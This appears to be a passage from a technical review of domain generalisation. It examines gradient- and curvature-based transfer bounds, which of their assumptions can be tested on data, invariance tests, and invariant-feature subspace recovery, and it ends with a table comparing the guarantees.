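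Like CMA, HGP penalises differences in gradients and curvature, but with target validation it averaged 67.9% on the five DomainBed datasets, below both CMA and ERM. Chen and colleagues suggest three explanations: the Hessian is calculated differently, the hyperparameter search is uncertain, and HGP applies its penalties from the start of training. If the timing of a penalty can affect accuracy this much, a difference in accuracy between two methods is weak evidence about the bound.

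The most direct evidence on transfer comes from Zhang and colleagues, who searched adversarially near the trained head for heads that transfer badly. They did this on RotatedMNIST, PACS, OfficeHome and a dataset of nearly half a million satellite images. Many algorithms, including ERM, learned features that transferred poorly. For DANN, which trains features to look alike in every domain, they found a head that lost about 2 points of source accuracy but about 10 points of target accuracy. Features learned with CORAL and with spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs, transferred better, though not on every dataset.

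Hemati and colleagues ran the same search on PACS and OfficeHome, and it did little to lower the target accuracy of HGP and Hutchinson's method. The theory predicts this result, which is better evidence than a benchmark average because it covers a whole neighbourhood of heads. But they do not compare the target accuracy after the search with the value of the bound.

### Bounds computed on trained networks

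Testing a bound requires calculating its value for a trained model and comparing that value with the model's actual target error. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) did this for domain adaptation with unlabelled target data in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*. They surveyed 25 papers with bounds on target error and found that none had computed its full bound.

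One set of experiments evaluated four bounds on two tasks, under favourable conditions. One task mixed plain handwritten digits with digits on photographic backgrounds, in different proportions in source and target. The other mixed two collections of chest X-rays. In both, the label depended on the image in the same way in source and target, and no image was more than about 11 times as likely in the target as in the source.

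All four bounds exceeded 1, the highest possible error rate, so they did not limit the error. Much of the excess came from the terms for finite samples, which in two of the bounds are multiplied by the terms for domain shift. These are *PAC-Bayes* bounds, which grow with the distance between the prior, a distribution over networks chosen in advance, and the distribution after training. Ordinary training moves the weights far from any uninformed prior, so Breitholtz and Johansson trained the network for one epoch on part of the data, centred the prior on the result, and evaluated the bound on the remaining data.

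This brought some of the bounds below 1. The tightest one that needs no target labels weights each source example by how much more likely it is in the target domain. It applies to networks with randomly perturbed parameters rather than to one particular network, and Breitholtz and Johansson assumed that the example weights were known exactly. The bounds were too loose to decide when to stop training, since they were generally not lowest when the target error was lowest. However, they tended to be lower for architectures that performed better.

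Neither Chen and colleagues nor Hemati and colleagues made such a comparison for the gradient and curvature bound, though it would be feasible for a linear head. One could fine-tune networks with ERM, Fishr and CMA, freeze each network's features, and build a target by mixing held-out source data in known proportions. For each set of features, one would then calculate the bound's three terms and search for the near-optimal head that transfers worst. If the bound explains the gains, the features with the smallest bound should also have the smallest measured transfer gap and the highest target accuracy.

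## Which assumptions can be checked on data?

To use the gradient and curvature bound on a trained network, a developer has to measure the bound's constants and decide whether its assumptions hold. The developer can verify some of these assumptions on data, and can refute others but never confirm them. Some assumptions concern a future domain, and the source data provide no information about it.

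### Small gradients

Near-invariance is the easiest assumption to examine, because it concerns only the source domains. The developer fixes the compromise head, computes the gradient of the loss on each example and averages the gradients within each domain. Samples can refute exact invariance but cannot confirm it, because sampling error can hide a small gradient. For example, if the per-example gradients for one weight have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 400 has a standard error of 0.05, so a true gradient of 0.03 is hard to distinguish from zero.

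The examples must not have been used in training. A linear head on 512 features can typically fit 400 numerical outcomes exactly, and the training gradient is then zero in every domain, even if the true gradient is not.

Data can, however, verify approximate invariance with a stated tolerance. Failing to detect a gradient isn't enough, since tests on small samples detect very little. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026), written for comparing models across repeated training runs, describes the standard remedy of reversing the usual test. The null hypothesis becomes that the difference is at least as large as a margin fixed before the experiment, and two one-sided tests must both reject it.

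Suppose the tolerance for one weight's gradient is 0.1 and the test has a 5% error rate. With 400 examples, the estimate must lie within 0.018 of zero to pass. Even if the true gradient is exactly zero, the estimate passes only 28% of the time. With 1,600 examples, it passes 98% of the time. Each source domain has to pass separately.

*Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (2025) relates these tests to *tolerant* tests, whose null hypothesis allows small deviations. The smallest separation each kind of test can detect is the same up to constants, so showing that a deviation is within a tolerance is not fundamentally harder than showing that it exceeds the tolerance.

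The bound uses the length of the whole gradient, which is harder to estimate. With 512 weights, if each gradient entry has a standard deviation of 1 across examples, the gradient estimated from 400 examples has a length of about 1.13 even when the true gradient is zero. The developer can remove this bias by splitting the examples in half and taking the inner product of the two average gradients. Its expected value is the squared length of the true gradient. If the entries vary independently and the inner product is zero, the true length is below about 0.45 with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1 requires about 8,000 examples per domain.

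### Invariance of the conditional distribution

The causal argument for invariant prediction requires the distribution of the label given the features to be the same in every domain, which small gradients do not guarantee. Tests of this condition can miss large violations. Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026), in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data*, give an example with $Y=X_1+\text{noise}$ and $X_2=X_1+U$. The variances of $X_1$ and $U$ are 1 and 4 in one domain, and 4 and 1 in the other. The best weight for predicting $Y$ from $X_2$ is 0.2 in the first domain and 0.8 in the second. A regression on the pooled data gives 0.5, and its errors have the same distribution in both domains. The usual test in invariant causal prediction compares the means and variances of these errors, so it misses the violation. The gradients at 0.5 are 3 and −3, so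 a gradient check would detect it.

Checking gradients can also miss differences between domains. In the earlier pair of domains with equal means but variances of 1 and 9, the same prediction has a zero gradient in both. But if the outcomes are normally distributed, the 90th percentile is 1.3 above the mean in the first domain and 3.8 above it in the second. A developer who needs to predict high values can use a quantile loss. However, Fu and Jiang (2026), in *Invariant quantile regression for heterogeneous environments*, point out that a zero gradient for that loss does not generally imply an invariant conditional quantile, because the gradient condition involves only averages over the domain.

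More general tests raise too many false alarms. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, simulated five domains with 10 input variables and a sample size of 2,000. The direct causes of $Y$ were invariant by construction, so every rejection of that set was a false alarm. The nominal false-alarm rate was 5%. For four of the designs, the table shows the range of false alarms across three kinds of causal mechanism.

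| Test design | False alarms | Detects a missing cause | Detects an added effect of $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare examples with similar predictions | 24–50% | 98% | 81% |
| Generalised covariance measure | 97–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Flexible regression, no grouping | 2–16% | 100% | 86% |
| Flexible regression, comparing examples with similar inputs | 6–9% | 100% | 28% |

The false alarms arise because interventions change the distribution of the inputs, and a test that does not fully account for the inputs can wrongly indicate a change in how the label depends on them. The generalised covariance measure requires predicting the domain from the inputs, and strong interventions make that prediction almost certain. Large differences between domains therefore make invariance more informative but harder to test.

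Patel chose the design in the last row, which shuffles the domain labels within groups of similar inputs. Its low power, shown in the last column, does little harm to Patel's procedure, which looks for the smallest invariant set and tests the direct causes before any larger set that contains them. Low power matters more to a developer who wants to know whether a trained network's features include an effect of the label, because a test with 28% power will wrongly pass features that do 72% of the time.

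Conditional independence tests are less well calibrated on small samples. *Empirically Calibrated Conditional Independence Tests* (2026) finds that two of these tests deviate from their nominal error rates even when their regression models are correct, and that the deviation grows with the number of features. Patel's recovery theorem also assumes that every non-invariant set departs from invariance by at least some margin, because no sample size is large enough to detect arbitrarily weak departures. Invariance cannot be checked where the domains' inputs do not overlap.

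Finding invariant features is computationally harder than checking given ones. For a given set of variables, one regression per domain shows whether the best weights agree. But 30 variables have more than a billion subsets. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether any subset has the same nonzero best linear weights in two domains, even if the developer knows all the covariances exactly.

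For each variable, Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb search for the most nearly invariant set of variables that leaves it out. If even that set is clearly not invariant, every invariant set must contain the variable. An optimisation solver can do this search without listing every subset, because it rules out many at once, and it can prove that its answer is the best. Its running time still rises quickly with the number of variables. A bootstrap sets the threshold for the test and controls false discoveries in large samples, provided the model is linear and no hidden cause affects both the inputs and the outcome.

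Even a perfect invariance test on the source domains cannot show whether a set of predictors will remain invariant in the target. In another example from Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, $X_1$ and $X_3$ cause $Y$, and $X_3$ depends on $X_2$ in the same way in every source domain, so both $\{X_1,X_3\}$ and $\{X_1,X_2\}$ are invariant across the sources. If the link between $X_2$ and $X_3$ changes in the target, only $\{X_1,X_3\}$ remains invariant. The invariance tests cannot distinguish the two sets, although in this example $\{X_1,X_3\}$ is favoured by its lower source risk.

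### The convex hull

Source data cannot show that a future domain will be a mixture of the sources. In some applications, the target domain does not exist until the developer deploys the predictor. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, describe an insurer whose premiums depend partly on the colour of a car. Customers can choose another colour to lower their premium without becoming less likely to make a claim, so the predictor changes the data.

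Unlabelled target data can refute the assumption that the target distribution is a mixture of the source distributions, because every feature mean in a mixture lies between the smallest and largest source means. If patients' mean ages at three source hospitals are 50, 58 and 61, a target hospital with a mean age of 67 is not a mixture of the three.

The same rule applies to any function of the inputs, including combinations of features, which can differ between domains even when the mean of each feature does not. In the coloured digits, about half the images in every domain are red and about half show a low digit, so neither mean distinguishes the target. But the colour matches the label implied by the digit's shape in 70% of images in one source and 65% in the other, compared with only 30% in the target. No mixture of the sources can have a rate below 65%.

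The mixture weights must also be the same for every feature. In the earlier example with two Gaussian sources, the equal mixture matches the target's mean but has a mean square of 9, while the target's is 5. Because 5 lies between the sources' mean squares of 1 and 17, checking each statistic separately would miss the contradiction.

Testing many features calls for a stricter threshold. With 512 features and 400 target examples, a developer who wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm should reject the assumption only if some feature's target mean lies more than about 0.2 standard deviations outside the source range, even if the source means are known exactly.

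Passing all these checks does not confirm the assumption. A target with the same inputs as one source but with every label reversed would pass, and only labelled target data could reveal the reversal. Before target data exist, a developer can hold out each source in turn and check whether it could be a mixture of the others. If most sources fail, there is little reason to expect the next domain to pass.

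### Strong convexity

For a linear head on fixed features, a developer can guarantee strong convexity by adding an L2 penalty, but a small $\nu$ gives a large ball of near-optimal heads, which makes the bound loose. The table uses the three-term bound without the remainder, with $g=0.05$, a Hessian difference of 0.5 and a tolerance of $\delta_S=0.02$.

| $\nu$ | Radius of the ball | Optimality-gap term | Gradient term | Hessian term | Sum |
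|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.125 | 0.20 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.0001 | 20 | 12.5 | 2 | 100 | 115 |

The assumption holds in all three rows, but the guarantee is useful only in the first. A stronger penalty would tighten the bound only for the penalised risk.

Curvature from the data avoids this problem but is harder to establish. For squared error, it is proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of the features' second-moment matrix. With 400 examples and 512 features, the sample eigenvalue is always zero. For cross-entropy, the curvature also depends on the head, so measuring it at the compromise head does not establish it elsewhere in the ball.

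### Fixed features

Whether the features are fixed depends on how the developer trains the network. The theorems cover only the head, and fine-tuning changes the layers below it, so $g$, $\nu$, the Hessians and the set of near-optimal heads all change at every step. Rescaling the features can shrink the gradients without changing any prediction, so a falling gradient penalty during training is not by itself evidence of better transfer.

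The developer can still apply the theorem after training by freezing the final features and measuring the constants on new examples from each source domain. If the target's joint distribution of inputs and labels is a mixture of the sources', the same is true of its features and labels. The theorem bounds the excess target risk relative to the best head on the frozen features. It does not show that fine-tuning improved the features, because the lowest target risk attainable with them may have risen.

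### Building invariance into the features

Instead of testing whether a head is nearly invariant, a developer can try to remove the features that prevent it. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, do this for the Gaussian model in which IRM can fail with too few domains. The input is a linear scrambling, $x=Az_c+Bz_e$, of stable features $z_c$ and $m$ spurious features $z_e$. Among examples with a positive label, the mean input in domain $i$ is

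$$\bar x_i=A\mu_c+B\mu_i .$$

The stable part is the same in every domain, so $\bar x_i-\bar x_j=B(\mu_i-\mu_j)$ contains only spurious directions. The first version of the algorithm, ISR-Mean, computes these class means and uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which they do not vary. It then projects the data onto those directions and trains an ordinary linear classifier with ERM. Unlike IRM, it does not require solving a difficult optimisation problem.

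In the earlier example, the stable mean is 0.5 and the two spurious means are $(1,0)$ in one domain and $(0,1)$ in the other. The class means are $(0.5,1,0)$ and $(0.5,0,1)$, which differ only along $(0,1,-1)$, so the algorithm cannot distinguish the stable feature from the spurious direction $(0,1,1)$, the same direction on which IRM failed. Adding a third domain with spurious means $(1,1)$ lets the algorithm identify both spurious directions. In general, ISR-Mean needs $m+1$ domains whose spurious means are not redundant.

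The second version, ISR-Cov, compares covariances within a class. Their difference between two domains is $(\sigma_i^2-\sigma_j^2)BB^\top$, which again involves only spurious directions. Two domains are enough if the variance of the spurious features differs between them. For problems with $k$ classes, *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam et al., 2023) uses the means of every class and needs only about $m/k+1$ domains. With 10 spurious features and five classes, that is three domains instead of 11.

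These guarantees replace near-invariance and the convex hull with assumptions about how the data arise. The scrambling must be linear, and the stable features must have the same distribution given the label in every domain. The theorems also assume unlimited data. The developer must know how many stable directions to keep, and the data can help determine this number only if there are many domains, because a class's means in $K$ domains vary in at most $K-1$ directions. If the means in 10 domains vary in only five directions, there are probably five spurious features. With three domains, the means can't vary in more than two directions, so if they vary in two, there could be two spurious features or many more.

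In simulations with five stable and five spurious features, ISR-Mean matched the best invariant predictor once there were more than five domains. ISR-Cov needed only two domains when the variances differed. On real data, Wang, Si and colleagues applied both versions to the features of trained networks, where the theory no longer holds. The table gives worst-group accuracy for networks trained with ERM.

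| Dataset | Original head | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.9% | 76.1% | 82.5% |
| CelebA | 46.4% | 55.4% | 79.7% |
| MultiNLI | 66.0% | 72.6% | 74.2% |

The gains are large, but the changes ranged from only −0.4 to 2.7 points for networks already trained to minimise the worst group's loss. Each of these datasets has only two domains, so the theorem for ISR-Mean covers at most one spurious feature in the two-class tasks. The model also assumes the same share of positive labels in every domain, but the domains in these datasets are defined by attributes that correlate with the label, so the best intercept would differ between domains even with the right features. A developer can check the outcome directly by measuring the gradients of a common head on the projected features.

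### Random domains and causal assumptions

The assumption that domains are randomly sampled holds by design if the developer draws both the training domains and the next one at random. Data can sometimes refute it, for instance when risks rise steadily from one year's hospitals to the next year's, but three or four domains are too few to show much.

For guarantees beyond the convex hull, unlabelled target data can show whether the inputs have shifted further than the developer allowed, but cannot show that the mechanism behind the outcome has stayed the same. A causal diagram can be partly tested on the source data. If it leaves a mechanism unmarked for two sources, both must share that mechanism with the target, and therefore with each other. A clear difference in that mechanism between the two sources refutes the diagram, but finding the same mechanism in both does not establish that the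 target shares it.

Chen and colleagues avoid causal assumptions partly because unobserved confounders make them hard to verify. They use a convex-hull assumption instead, which is easier to refute but no easier to confirm.

### The guarantees and their assumptions

In the table, $d$ is the number of inputs, $r$ the rank of the features, $m$ the number of spurious features and $n$ the number of variables in a causal model.

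| Guarantee | Target domains covered | What must be invariant | Model and number of domains | What data can test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer measure between sources | Mixtures of the sources | Nothing | Any model, any number of domains | Source risks; unlabelled target data can refute the mixture |
| Hessian alignment | Mixtures of the sources | One head, exactly optimal in every source | Strongly convex risk, fixed features, two or more domains | Sources can refute the shared optimum; mixture as above |
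| Gradient and curvature bound | Mixtures of the sources | One head, with small gradients in every source | Strongly convex risk, fixed features, two or more domains | Sources can verify a tolerance on the gradients; mixture as above |
| IRM for linear regression | Any domain with the same stable relation | That relation, exactly | Linear model, more than $d-r+d/r$ diverse domains | Sources can refute invariance, but not confirm it for the target |
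| Invariant-feature subspace recovery | Any domain with the same stable features given the label | Those features' distribution, exactly | Linear Gaussian model; $m+1$ domains using means, two using covariances | Many domains can indicate $m$ |
| Persistence of near-invariance | All but a share $\delta'$ of randomly drawn domains | One head, with small gradients in every source | Linear causal model, on the order of $n^4/\delta'$ domains | Source gradients; random sampling holds by design |
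| Quantile risk minimisation | A chosen share of randomly drawn domains | Nothing | Any model; 738 domains to fix the share within five points for one predictor | Source risks; random sampling as above |
| Domain shattering dimension | All but a small share of randomly drawn domains | Nothing, but one classifier must do fairly well everywhere | Number of domains grows with the dimension | Source errors; the dimension is usually hard to compute |
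| Shifts of bounded strength | Input shifts up to a chosen size | The outcome's mechanism, exactly | Linear model; sources that shift in the same directions, or a limit on unknown effects | Unlabelled target data can refute the size limit |
| Causal diagram bound | Any domain that fits the diagram | Every unmarked mechanism, exactly | Known diagram, any number of domains | Differences between sources can refute the diagram |
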